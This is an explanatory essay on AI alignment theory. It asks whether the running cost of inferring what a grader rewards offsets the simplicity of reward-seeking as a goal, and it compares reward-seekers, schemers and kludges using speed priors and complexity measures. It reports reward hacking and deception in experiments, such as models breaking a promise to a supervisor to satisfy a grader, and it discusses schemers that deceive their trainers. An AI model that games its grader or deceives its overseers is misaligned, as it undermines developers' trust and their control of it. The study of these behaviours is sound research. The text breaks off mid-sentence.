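# Does the running cost of working out what the grader rewards offset the simplicity of reward as a goal?

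## The case for reward as a simple goal, and the objection from running cost

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. AI safety researchers have long asked what such a system ends up aiming at. It might aim at whatever its developers had in mind when they set the tasks, or it might aim at the score, which the literature calls reward-seeking. Reward-seeking worries people because a score is only a stand-in for what developers want. A system that aims at the score will cheat wherever cheating scores well, and a very capable one might try to take over the scoring process.

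One argument for expecting reward-seekers is that "get reward" is a short goal that covers every training task, and training seems to favor short descriptions over long ones. The objection is that a reward-seeker has to work out, task by task, what the scorer rewards, while a system with ready-made responses can skip that step. Nobody has settled whether this running cost is big enough to cancel the advantage of the shorter goal, and the published estimates are rough.

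### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and large models have a trillion or more. Producing one token takes one forward pass, in which the network runs the text through all its layers in order and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps in a single pass can each depend on the one before. A model can get around this limit by writing out reasoning before its answer, because each token it writes becomes input to later passes, so the chain of steps can grow as long as the text.

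Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text, which gives it broad knowledge, including some knowledge of how people test and grade AI systems. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and makes up a growing share of training. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes a substantial increase in the scale of reinforcement learning during 2025, and leaves open whether it gives models goals of their own.

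The policy is the trained model, seen as a rule that turns what it observes into actions. An episode is one attempt at a task, from prompt to score. The grader is whatever produces the score, such as a set of automated tests, a reward model (a second network that predicts human ratings), a language model acting as judge, or a mix of these. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, December 2025) gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a reward model's score. An episode may not match a transcript. *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. Under this definition, if developers score a model separately for admitting that it cheated, the confession belongs to a different episode from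 the work it describes.

In the simplest version of the training algorithm, each episode changes the parameters as follows:

change in parameters ∝ R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to token aₜ after the text sₜ, and its gradient (∇) is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. R is the episode's reward, which developers usually measure against the average of other attempts. The standard practice with language models is to give a single reward at the end, as Redwood Research notes, so every token in the episode shares the same R. The search called gradient descent consists of many small steps like this. The formula has no term for why the policy chose a token or how much computation went into the choice.

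### Three kinds of policy that earn the same reward

Since only the score enters the update, policies with very different aims can do equally well in training. Mallen and Shlegeris sort them into three families. Suppose one of the tests for their coding agent is wrong, so that only incorrect code passes it. A reward-seeker concludes that this test counts toward the score and writes code to pass it. A schemer does the same because a high score helps it get through training with its influence intact, and it wants that influence for some goal beyond the episode (paperclips, in the traditional example). The third family is the kludge, a collection of stored heuristics and narrow drives that together earn high reward. A kludge might contain a rule like "when a test fails, change the code until it passes" and a preference for tidy comments, which the reward model happens to score highly, but no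 view about who is grading.

The reward-seeker belongs to a larger group that Mallen and Shlegeris call fitness-seekers, which also includes policies whose goal is to be deployed, whether or not deployment brings reward. The simplicity argument applies to much of this group, and the reward-seeker is its standard example.

Mallen's follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (May 2026), explains why the distinction matters even when the behavior looks the same. If there is a single best way to score, all three families converge on it during training but behave differently afterwards. A competent reward-seeker has a reason to pursue its score by new means as they become available, whereas a kludge tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently.

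A policy that does what its developers intended is missing from the list because it earns less reward from a flawed grader when it writes correct code that fails the faulty test. Training could still produce such a policy. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without trying cheats that would have earned more reward, so their behavior stays closer to what they learned from text. On their account, high reward is strong evidence about which policy training will produce, but the rest of the prediction has to rest on a prior, meaning considerations other than the score. Much of that prior is inductive bias, the tendency of training to find some solutions rather than others that earn the same reward. Training may be biased toward simplicity and toward speed, and these two biases seem to favor opposite kinds of solution.

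### The simplicity argument

With the kludge as the rival, the argument runs:

1. One goal fits every training context. Whatever the task and whoever the grader, "get reward" favors the highest-scoring action available.
2. That goal takes few parameters to specify, whereas a kludge needs separate heuristics and drives for separate kinds of task.
3. Among policies that earn about the same reward, training favors the more compact.
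4. So, other things being equal, training favors a reward-seeker over a kludge.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. Premise 2 is plausible because a capable model already has a concept of reward. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith discusses the idea that a goal can work as a pointer, so that the network represents reward once, in its world model, and the goal only has to point to that representation. Carlsmith doubts that pointing at one concept is much simpler than pointing at another, and concludes that schemers gain very little from having simpler goals. Reward as a goal could have a larger simplicity advantage over a kludge, which needs a list of stored responses instead of one pointer, but only if the list is long. Mallen and Shlegeris themselves allow that developers may use just a handful of reward functions, in which case one drive for each would be enough.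 *Physics of RL* (2026), which studies a toy mathematical model, offers the corresponding hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

Premise 3 is the shakiest. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means. It can mean the length of a program that would reproduce what the network does, or the number of parameters the network uses to do it. Carlsmith mostly works with the second, because the parameters available in training really are limited. Carlsmith's main reason for expecting a preference for simplicity is that a policy that uses fewer parameters to represent its goal has more left for earning reward. Carlsmith also cites evidence from Mingard and colleagues that randomly chosen parameters tend to produce simple functions, so the search is biased toward simplicity before any reward is given. But Carlsmith cautions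 that a bias toward simple functions may help networks because patterns in the world tend to be simple, whereas a goal isn't a pattern in the world that the network could get right or wrong.

A related argument, based on frequency, is often made alongside this one. Redwood Research suggests that a widely applicable motive may win out because training reinforces it in more situations, which would hold even if length made no difference in training. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing text. A reader replied under the post that models do memorize some training passages word for word, and that the memorized share seems to grow with model size. One network can therefore contain both general patterns and memorized text, so a general goal need not displace every narrower one.

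### The objection: a short goal is not a short computation

In Go, a program with a short description can require an impractical amount of computation. A program that plays perfectly needs only the rules and an instruction to search every possible continuation. It would fit on a few pages, but it could not finish choosing its first move in any practical amount of time. A trained network takes millions of parameters to describe but moves immediately. Something similar holds for minds in general. In a review of trade-offs in cognition, Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) observe that more flexible learning algorithms tend to need more computation.

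Applied to reward, the objection has this form:

1. "Get reward" does not name an action. To act on it, a policy must first work out what the current grader rewards, a step that can go by the name of grader inference, and then find an action that satisfies it.
2. Graders and tasks differ, so the policy has to do this in each episode. A stored heuristic goes from the type of task to the response without that step.
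3. Grader inference draws on limited resources: serial steps, network capacity, written tokens.
4. Training disfavors policies that spend more of these resources for the same result.
5. So a reward-seeker carries a cost that a kludge does not, and if the cost is large enough it offsets the shorter goal.

This reasoning was first applied to schemers. *Deception? I ain't got time for that* points out that deceptive programs must use computation to plan their deception, and proposes training with a "speed prior", a bias toward programs that compute less, to weed them out. A reward-seeker computes less than a schemer because it skips the reasoning about why reward serves some distant goal. Mallen and Shlegeris note that the same consideration might favor kludges over both reward-seekers and schemers, since context-specific heuristics are faster and more reliable.

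One reply to premise 2 is that a policy can store the conclusions of its reasoning about graders and reuse them. Redwood Research says that most of the reasoning done by a close relative of the reward-seeker "can be cached", and Mallen and Shlegeris likewise expect reward-seekers to be able to gain the speed of context-specific heuristics. But every stored conclusion takes up parameters, so a reward-seeker that avoids the running cost this way loses some of the compactness that made it attractive.

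### Simplicity of the goal and simplicity of the whole network

Talk of "simplicity" in this debate has usually meant the simplicity of a goal taken in isolation. Mallen and Shlegeris flag this, and contrast it with the simplicity of the entire configuration of weights involved in pursuing the goal. The two come apart easily. Carlsmith describes a toy analysis by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that adds up the complexity of a model like this:

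complexity of the policy ≈ complexity of its world model + complexity of its optimization procedure + complexity of its goal

Hubinger holds the first two terms equal across the policies he compares, so a shorter goal means a shorter policy. Carlsmith's *Clean vs. messy goal-directedness* calls the parts a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", and says debates about what an AI will want generally hold the engine roughly constant.

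The simplicity argument depends on how simple the whole network is, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together. Saving parameters in one part doesn't help if another part needs them. A simpler goal is enough to make the network simpler only if the rest of the network is the same, which is a lot to assume when comparing a reward-seeker with a kludge. A kludge may have no separate part that represents a goal. A reward-seeker needs circuitry to infer what the grader rewards and turn that into a plan. It also needs most of the kludge's practical skills, since knowing that the grader rewards fast code isn't enough to write it. Carlsmith makes the corresponding point about schemers, whose extra reasoning may take extra parameters in addition to making the algorithm run longer.

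Defenders of the simplicity argument can reply that pretraining gives any capable model general reasoning and a good deal of knowledge about graders, whichever kind of policy it later becomes. If those are already in place, aiming them at reward adds little complexity, and the comparison is between one pointer to reward and the kludge's many separate drives, along with the triggers that switch them on. This answers the objection that the argument ignores circuitry, but not the objection that running the circuitry takes computation.

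### Two ways for running cost to count

Premise 4 of the objection is that training disfavors heavy computation. The update formula has no term for the amount of computation, so it must affect training in some other way. Carlsmith distinguishes two possibilities. In the "contributors to reward" frame, properties like simplicity and speed matter only insofar as they change the score. In the "extra criteria" frame, training selects for them in addition to reward, through its inductive biases.

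Working out what the grader rewards can lower a model's reward. Developers may subtract points for long answers. If an episode has a token limit, reasoning about the grader leaves fewer tokens for the task. Within a forward pass, inferring what the grader rewards could also take up capacity that the task needs.

In the comments on the Mallen and Shlegeris post, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether a speed prior is really a prior, since slowness could surely count against a way of thinking only by leading to lower reward. The reply accepted this for length penalties but gave two exceptions where speed could matter apart from reward. The depth of the network strictly limits the number of serial steps in a forward pass, and gradient descent might have a built-in bias toward shorter serial computations.

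Of these exceptions, the depth limit is certain, but it only rules out inferences too long to fit in a single forward pass. It doesn't penalize length among those that fit. When an inference doesn't fit, the policy has to guess or reason in writing, so the harm still shows up largely in the score. A bias in gradient descent toward faster computation would penalize slowness directly, but in the reply it is only a possibility. Thornley's view therefore covers most of what anyone can identify with confidence.

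If running cost matters only through its effect on reward, the objection applies only where working out what the grader rewards lowers the score on net. Sometimes it raises the score. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that a policy which cares only about passing correct tests misses the reward for passing faulty ones. Where a stored heuristic already earns the maximum score, thinking about the grader can't improve it, and lowers it only if length is penalized or the thinking crowds out the task. If the scores are tied, an independent bias toward simplicity would still operate, but there would be no pressure toward speed. The objection is thus weakest where computation is plentiful and the grader ignores length.

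Simplicity can also be measured in terms of reward, since a simpler goal frees parameters for other uses. This lets Carlsmith weigh extra compute against simplicity for schemers, comparing a tenth of a percent of compute with a millionth of the parameters. If simplicity and speed are instead treated as criteria in addition to reward, there is no such way to convert one into the other. Hubinger has suggested to Carlsmith that the two frames address the same question: one holds the biases fixed and compares reward, while the other holds performance fixed and compares biases. Carlsmith isn't persuaded that this makes the choice of frame irrelevant, and offers the analogy of predicting which house someone will buy. If the buyer searches very hard for the lowest price and also has some other tastes that nobody understands well, Carlsmith would look at price.

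There is little evidence about the poorly understood priors. When a reader of the December 2025 post asked for work on them newer than Carlsmith's report, the reply in the comments cited only one piece, by Vivek Hebbar. Both effects may also be too small to matter. Training tolerates small inefficiencies, and Carlsmith thinks differences of this size could easily be outweighed by incidental factors such as how much a developer lets the model write or how early training stops.

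## What a reward-seeker computes that stored heuristics do not

The running cost depends on which computations a reward-seeker performs that other policies can skip. A coding task makes these computations easy to identify. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function called `nthroot_mod` that finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that the function omits the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. Suppose a coding agent has to repair the function, given this report and the library's code. Hidden tests then run the repaired function on inputs the agent hasn't seen, and a reward model rates the code's style. The reward is the sum of the two scores.

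Developers do build mixed graders like this. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one for code repair that combines unit tests, constraints on the agent's behavior and evaluation by a model, with partial credit for passing some of the tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends that, where possible, secondary qualities earn reward only when the code runs correctly. A reward-seeker therefore has to work out both what the parts of the grader are and how they combine.

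### One repair, step by step

The table sets the reward-seeker beside a kludge and an instruction-follower, meaning a policy that tries to do what the user asked.

| Step | Kludge | Instruction-follower | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize the task | Match the report to a stored type, "missing special case" | Same | Same |
| Settle what counts as success | Skip | Infer what the user wants from the report and the code | **Extra:** infer what the hidden tests check, what style the reward model favors and how much each counts |
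| Write a fix | Apply the stored response: add a line for the special case and a tidy comment | Write a fix that meets the request | Write one or more candidate fixes |
| Evaluate it | Run the visible tests out of habit | Check the fix against the request | **Extra:** predict the score of each candidate |
| Choose | Submit | Submit | Submit the candidate with the highest predicted score |

In idealized form, the extra steps are an expected-value calculation. If c is a candidate fix and g is a grader the policy might be facing, then

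predicted score of c = Σ_g P(g | prompt) × [test points g gives c + style points g gives c]

An example with invented numbers shows when this calculation changes the answer. Suppose passing the hidden tests is worth 1 point and style is worth at most 0.2. A narrow fix handles only the reported case and gets the full 0.2 for style. A broad fix also makes the function work when p is not prime, but loses 0.1 for style because it changes more code than the user asked for. Let q be the probability that the hidden tests include values of p that aren't prime. The narrow fix's predicted score is (1 − q) + 0.2 and the broad fix's is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the broad fix is better when q is above 10%.

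The bug report is real and comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the hidden tests for this task cover two problems missing from the description, so models often make the described fix and still fail. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found tests for unmentioned functionality in 18.8% of them. With the invented scores above, a policy that knew its task had such tests should write the broad fix. These 26 or so tasks make up only about 5% of the whole benchmark, so if such tests are rare in the other tasks, a policy that couldn't tell which tasks had them should write the narrow fix. A kludge whose stored response is the narrow fix submits it in both cases, which avoids the calculation but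 sometimes fails the hidden tests.

Whether a reward-seeker has to run these steps depends partly on the definition. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris use talk of motivations only to predict a model's behavior, and make no claim about whether the model contains mechanisms that correspond to them. By that definition, a policy could count as a reward-seeker while computing very little of what the right-hand column lists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a policy is reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. The objection from running cost fully applies only to policies that are reward-seeking in this stricter sense.

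Cheating alone doesn't show that a policy is a reward-seeker. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. The model may do this from a narrow learned habit, without reasoning about reward. Such a habit counts as a stored heuristic.

### The extra cost compared with following instructions

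The table makes the kludge look cheaper than it could be in practice. A stored response to "missing special case" is useless until the policy has read which case is missing, so any policy that can do this work infers something about what is wanted while it runs. The relevant cost is the additional computation a reward-seeker needs after it has understood the request:

marginal cost = cost of inferring the grader, given the request − savings from ignoring what the grader doesn't check

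For many tasks the first term is close to zero, because a fix that does what the user asked also passes the tests. The evaluation group METR ran a small check of this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 31 proposed code changes (pull requests, or PRs) that had failed the automated tests for 27 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tests had rejected a valid change on only one task.

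OpenAI found many more faults. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited had serious problems in the tests or the description. The two results are closer than they look, because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that models often fail, and its faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. METR's maintainers could also reject working code for its quality, which would hide some cases where the tests were too strict. Both results concern a benchmark, and the rates may differ in the tasks developers use for training.

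Ambiguity in a request doesn't necessarily make a reward-seeker compute more than an instruction-follower. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which audits the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, notes that studying nearby code and the project's conventions can often resolve reasonable ambiguity. An instruction-follower also has reason to study them, since users generally want code that fits their project.

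The savings in the second term can even make the marginal cost negative. METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Code quality was one of the reasons. So when the grader consists only of tests, it doesn't check everything users want, and a reward-seeker could save effort by ignoring the rest. In the `nthroot_mod` example, the style reward model removes some of that saving and adds a second grader whose scores the policy has to predict.

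The size of the first term depends more on how well hidden the grader's criteria are than on how far they depart from the request. Højmark and colleagues describe a test in which the user asks for a random odd number while a stray block of metadata reveals a grader that rewards even ones. A late checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from an o3 training run without safety training answered 4. The grader rewarded the opposite of what the user requested, but the model only had to read the metadata to find this out.

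At the other extreme, some criteria are so well hidden that inference is hopeless. OpenAI found that 35.5% of its audited tasks had tests that enforce specific implementation details. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct repair fails unless it happens to use that name. Reasoning harder about the grader won't produce the name, and a reward-seeker that tried would spend computation for nothing. In a similar task, which required a new parameter called `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 did supply the right name. Its written reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's release notes, and observed in passing that hidden tests would check the new behavior. The model's success came from something it had already learned, and the remark about the grader took one short sentence. (What longer reasoning of this kind costs in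 tokens is a separate question.)

In the remaining cases, the prompt contains clues to the grader's criteria and the policy has to reason from them, for example to decide whether the tests probably include values of p that aren't prime. Experts find such judgments difficult even when they can see the tests. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, weak test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, was the human reviewers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. A policy meant to do only as much as the tests check would have to make the same judgment without seeing them. Working out what the grader rewards is most likely to take substantial computation in these cases, and nobody has measured how common they are in training.

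### Where the complexity goes

The goal "get reward" leaves out everything in the two extra cells of the table, so the rest of the network has to hold it. Besides the inference procedure, a reward-seeker needs knowledge of graders, for example that hidden tests often probe edge cases, or that reward models tend to like certain kinds of comment:

weights of a reward-seeker ≈ task skills + pointer to reward + inference procedure + knowledge of graders

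weights of a kludge ≈ task skills + triggers + stored responses

Defenders of the simplicity argument reply that pretraining may already have supplied much of the first list. A model that has learned to predict bug reports and code reviews has had to learn what tests usually cover and what reviewers complain about. Inferring what someone wants from indirect evidence also helps predict almost any text written by people. Højmark and colleagues go further and argue that any capably trained model has strong reason to represent the user, the grader and the developer, since it talks to the user, is scored by the grader and is trained by the developer. They present this as an expectation and use it to justify their method.

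Their main experiment does give some indirect evidence about the inference procedure. They trained copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that stated what different parties reward or prefer. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers left out descriptions of models acting on these preferences so that the copies would have no behavior to imitate. They gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. With a late checkpoint of the o3 run, the copy whose documents said the grader rewards completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy.

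So the network could already turn a new fact about the grader into a different action, and the training only had to supply the fact. If that is typical, the inference procedure adds few weights to a model at that stage, and most of the extra memory or computation for a new grader goes to storing or finding out what it rewards.

Pretraining may not account for all of this, though. The gap was much smaller at an earlier checkpoint from the same run, where the figures were 40% and 24%. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened the connection between the model's beliefs about the grader and its behavior, even if the concepts were there before. It may have built new circuitry, or only made the model rely more on circuitry it already had. The experiment can't distinguish between these, and only new circuitry would count against the reward-seeker's simplicity.

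A model can also know about a grader without using that knowledge during a task. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the same team reports that models sometimes failed to bring up the implanted facts while working, although they could state them correctly when asked. The researchers suspect that on harder or more agentic coding tasks the model "locks in" on the work and never pauses to think about the grader. If so, a reward-seeker has the extra step of recalling what it knows about the grader, and this may be hardest when the task itself needs the most computation. Their explanation is an impression from running the experiments, and the weak recall could also come from a flaw in how the synthetic documents taught the facts.

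A policy has to learn the quirks of a particular grader from training or from the prompt, because pretraining can't teach them. These quirks include the exact weight on style or a reward model's unexplained tendency to score some phrase highly.

### Learning across episodes and inferring within one

Such peculiarities give the objection a statistical form. Gradient descent uses the scores from a very large number of episodes and can shape a stored response to fit them. A reward-seeker has to infer within a single episode what the grader rewards, and if the only reward comes at the end, it sees no score until it has finished.

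Suppose the style reward model gives 0.05 points more to a function with a docstring, a short description at its top, and that scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference in average score between n attempts with a docstring and n without one has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/n). The 0.05 advantage equals two standard errors when n is 800, so detecting the preference with any confidence takes 1,600 attempts. Gradient descent can still learn the preference, because each update nudges the weights slightly toward docstrings and the noise averages out over training. But a policy could not work out the preference within one episode, however long it reasoned, if neither the prompt nor its prior knowledge gave any hint of it.

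The argument is sound within its limits, but it seems to compare a trained kludge with an untrained reward-seeker. Gradient descent adjusts a reward-seeker's beliefs along with everything else. When an attempt with a docstring scores well, the update can strengthen a habit of writing docstrings or a belief that graders of this kind like them, and nothing in the update formula favors one over the other. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) note in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can put information about the training objective into a policy without making it part of the policy's goal, for instance as a prior over the tasks it is likely to receive. A reward-seeker can therefore draw on the same 1,600 attempts as the kludge, but it then has to store the graders' preference too.

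Hubinger and colleagues compare policies that store the whole training objective in their weights with policies whose goal points to a model of that objective. They call the second kind corrigibly aligned, and it is the closest thing in their scheme to a reward-seeker. Such a policy needs a shorter description because it can fill in parts of the objective during each run from information in its environment, such as the prompt. If a thousand projects each have a file setting out their coding conventions, a procedure for reading the file is much more compact than a thousand sets of conventions.

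Hubinger and colleagues concede that inferring the objective during each run takes time, but say it is unclear how much. They suggest that for a schemer, watching for chances to defect could take little work compared with solving a complex task. Inferring what the grader rewards may well also take comparatively little work when a repair takes an agent hours, but this is less likely when the whole task is a one-line answer.

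Looking things up in the prompt may also be easier to learn. Mark Xu's *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* points out that gradient descent has diminishing returns when it refines a goal, because once the goal agrees with the training objective in 99% of cases, only the remaining 1% can improve it. A policy that works out the objective while it runs doesn't need to see many of those rare cases, because it can apply all its reasoning ability to the first one it meets. Xu uses this to argue that training favors deceptive policies, but a reward-seeker with no hidden long-term goal should get the same benefit, since it also works out the objective at run time.

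Gradient descent still has to build the pointer, and Xu observes that building it has diminishing returns too. In his example, a policy is trained to protect swans but its goal points only to white ones, and training can correct the error only when a black swan appears. Likewise, a coding agent's goal could point to "the tests pass" instead of "reward", and only episodes in which the style score makes a difference would correct it.

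A kludge can also use information in the prompt. "Follow the conventions file if there is one" is a stored heuristic, and it provides most of the compactness that Hubinger and colleagues describe without representing who is grading. Under this reply, reward-seekers therefore have an advantage of their own only where the prompt contains clues about the grader that a task-focused policy would have no reason to use. The even-number metadata was such a clue. The `nthroot_mod` report and surrounding code contain plenty of information about the function but very little about the reward model that will score its style.

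## How much description length a longer running time is worth

Suppose a reward-seeker does need extra computation to work out what the grader rewards. Whether this cancels the advantage of its shorter goal depends on how many bits of description a step of computation is worth. Theoretical computer science has several measures that combine description length and running time, and they give very different answers for the same pair of policies.

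### Length and time in one measure

The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. It ignores running time, so a program that runs for a million years can beat one that finishes at once. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, set out two ways to take time into account. One is to fix a time limit in advance and look for the shortest program that finishes within it. The other is Levin's measure, Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

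Kt(x) = minimum over programs p that output x of [length of p in bits + log₂(steps p takes)]

A running time of 1,024 steps counts as 10 bits of description length, and 2,048 steps counts as 11. Each doubling adds one bit, whether it is from ten steps to twenty or from a billion to two billion.

A speed prior turns the same idea into probabilities. It is a probability distribution over strings, fixed before any data arrive, that gives low probability to strings that take long to compute. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, introduced the original version. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that follows Kt more directly. In each version, the probability of a string is a sum over the programs that output it. Up to a constant factor, each program contributes:

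- Schmidhuber's prior: 2^(−2 × length) / running time
- the variant: 2^(−length) / running time

Doubling the running time halves a program's contribution in both priors, a loss of one bit of probability. In Schmidhuber's prior, an extra bit of program quarters the contribution, so doubling the time is equivalent to adding only half a bit of program. In the variant, it is equivalent to adding a whole bit. Neither rate is special, since *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) treats Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's measure as two points on a continuum that allows any relative weighting of length and the logarithm of running time.

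Filan and colleagues proved that a predictor using their variant does nearly as well as one that knows the true source of the data, provided that some program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length). On a deterministic sequence of n symbols, it makes only on the order of log n errors. They proved the same for Schmidhuber's prior on deterministic sequences, but left random ones open. The guarantee is this strong because the penalty for running time is so small. If the best program takes n² steps to produce n symbols, the penalty is 2 log₂ n bits, or about 40 bits for a million symbols.

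Another of their results is worse for slow policies, but only for those whose running time grows faster than that of the best program. As the sequence grows, these programs contribute a vanishing share of the total. The result doesn't affect a program that is slower by a constant factor. If a reward-seeker takes four times as many steps as a kludge in every episode, its penalty stays at two bits however many episodes there are.

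Filan and colleagues show that neither prior is computable in polynomial time, so no efficient training process could apply either exactly. If either were, a fast program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing the symbol with the lower predicted probability. The predictor would get every symbol wrong, although the theorem allows it only a logarithmic number of errors. A hard time limit has a similar problem. If secure one-way functions (a basic ingredient of cryptography) exist, then according to Goldberg and colleagues, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide in general whether a string has a program of a given length that finishes within a given time. These measures can therefore describe at most a tendency of gradient descent.

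### The same two policies under three rules

Suppose a reward-seeker's description is 1,000 bits shorter than the kludge's, but the reward-seeker takes 400 steps to run instead of 100 because it has to work out what the grader rewards. These numbers are invented.

| Rule | Charge for the 300 extra steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, as in Kt | log₂(400) − log₂(100) = 2 bits | The reward-seeker is ahead by 998 bits |
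| Fixed price of c bits per step | 300c bits | The reward-seeker is ahead if c is below about 3.3 |
| Hard limit on steps | Nothing within the limit | The reward-seeker is ahead by 1,000 bits if the limit is at least 400 steps, and impossible otherwise |

Under the logarithmic rule, the objection from running time has almost no force. The reward-seeker would have to run 2^1000 times as long as the kludge (a 302-digit number) to lose its advantage. Adding more bits per doubling of running time would save the objection only if the increase were enormous. Going from 100 steps to 400 is only two doublings, so each would have to add 500 bits.

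The effect of a fixed penalty per step depends on which steps count. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger distinguishes penalizing the largest number of steps on any input from penalizing the average over a distribution of inputs. If the reward-seeker needs its 300 extra steps in only a tenth of episodes, the average is 30 and the break-even penalty rises to 33 bits a step. If the maximum is penalized, the break-even stays at 3.3 bits, because one episode that needs the extra steps is enough to set the maximum. If the reward-seeker needed them in every episode and the penalty applied to all steps over a million episodes of training, the break-even would fall to about 1/300,000 of a bit. Description length is counted once while running time recurs, so a penalty per step means little unless the period it covers is specified.

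Circuits give one natural way to convert running time into description length. A circuit here is a network of logic gates without loops, so every operation needs its own gate, and a longer computation needs a longer description. Hubinger points out that the number of gates is therefore a kind of description length, so there is no need to choose an exchange rate. In a circuit of a million gates, describing one gate takes roughly 40 bits, because each of its two inputs could come from any of about a million places. At that rate, 300 extra gates add about 12,000 bits, twelve times what the shorter goal saves.

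There is some reason to take this penalty more seriously than the logarithmic one. Goldberg and colleagues describe threshold circuits, whose gates take weighted votes of their inputs, as a discrete analogue of neural networks, and a circuit's complexity is usually measured by its number of gates and its depth. But the penalty of 40 bits a step applies only when each step needs new gates. If a policy can run the same circuitry again, as a language model does for every token it writes, the circuitry counts only once.

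Under a hard limit on running time, unlike under either penalty, the reward-seeker keeps its whole 1,000-bit advantage if the limit is 400 steps and loses all of it if the limit is 399. The fixed depth of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, resembles a hard limit on the number of serial steps in one forward pass.

A reward-seeker's extra computation therefore supports the objection only if training penalizes steps roughly in proportion to their number, or if the extra steps exceed some limit. If the penalty is logarithmic, training favors the goal with the shorter description for any plausible slowdown.

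### Speed priors as a defense against deceptive policies

The hope of eliminating schemers with a speed prior rests on a conjecture by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. Hubinger argued against the conjecture in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), where a minimal circuit is the smallest one that solves a task. Some tasks are themselves learning problems, such as "classify this image according to this training data". The fastest way to handle many of these is probably to search for a good policy and then run it. A fast search takes a policy that is easy to find rather than looking for the fastest one, and Hubinger expects such policies to be simple. Selecting the outer program for speed would therefore not select the policy it finds for speed. If the search produces a deceptive policy on even one task, the minimal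 circuit for all the tasks together behaves deceptively on that task.

A commenter on the post asked why the fastest program would search at all, when it could have the best policies built in. It could use nested if-statements to identify the task and then run the right policy, which is close to a kludge. Hubinger answered that storing policies takes a lot of space when the set of tasks is large enough. He gave the example of finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where a general method like gradient descent seems hard to beat. The commenter accepted that a lookup table would lose in that case but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics. They disagreed about whether stored answers keep their advantage as the number of tasks grows, and neither had measurements.

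Even a lookup takes time to run. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* noted that a circuit needs a depth of about log n to find an entry in a table of n items. With a million stored responses, selecting the right one takes about 20 levels of gates. This is a small amount, but under a rule that penalizes steps, it still counts against the kludge.

A strong bias toward speed also has side effects. Hubinger describes a model trained to predict spheres bouncing in a box, which mostly collide with their near neighbors during training. A bias toward simplicity favors one rule for collisions between any two spheres, while a bias toward speed favors checking only neighbors, which is quicker in training but fails once the spheres mix. In defense of speed priors, he replies that sufficiently diverse training, with plenty of mixing, would teach the general rule anyway. He adds that a strong enough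 bias toward speed leaves only a table of memorized answers, so any usable speed prior needs a substantial simplicity component, which restores the advantage of short goals.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) attempts the combined comparison. It compares three programs:

- An honest program stores a good proxy for the training objective and pursues it.
- A simple schemer stores only a very simple goal of its own. In every episode it works out that it should satisfy the training objective, and then what that objective is.
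- A fast schemer stores the proxy and a simple goal, plus a test for whether training is over, such as whether anyone has published the factors of a famously hard number.

The fast schemer loses to the honest program on both counts, since it stores more and also has to run the test. The simple schemer stores less but runs longer, so the result depends on the exchange rate. If one step is worth r bits, then storing the objective is cheaper when:

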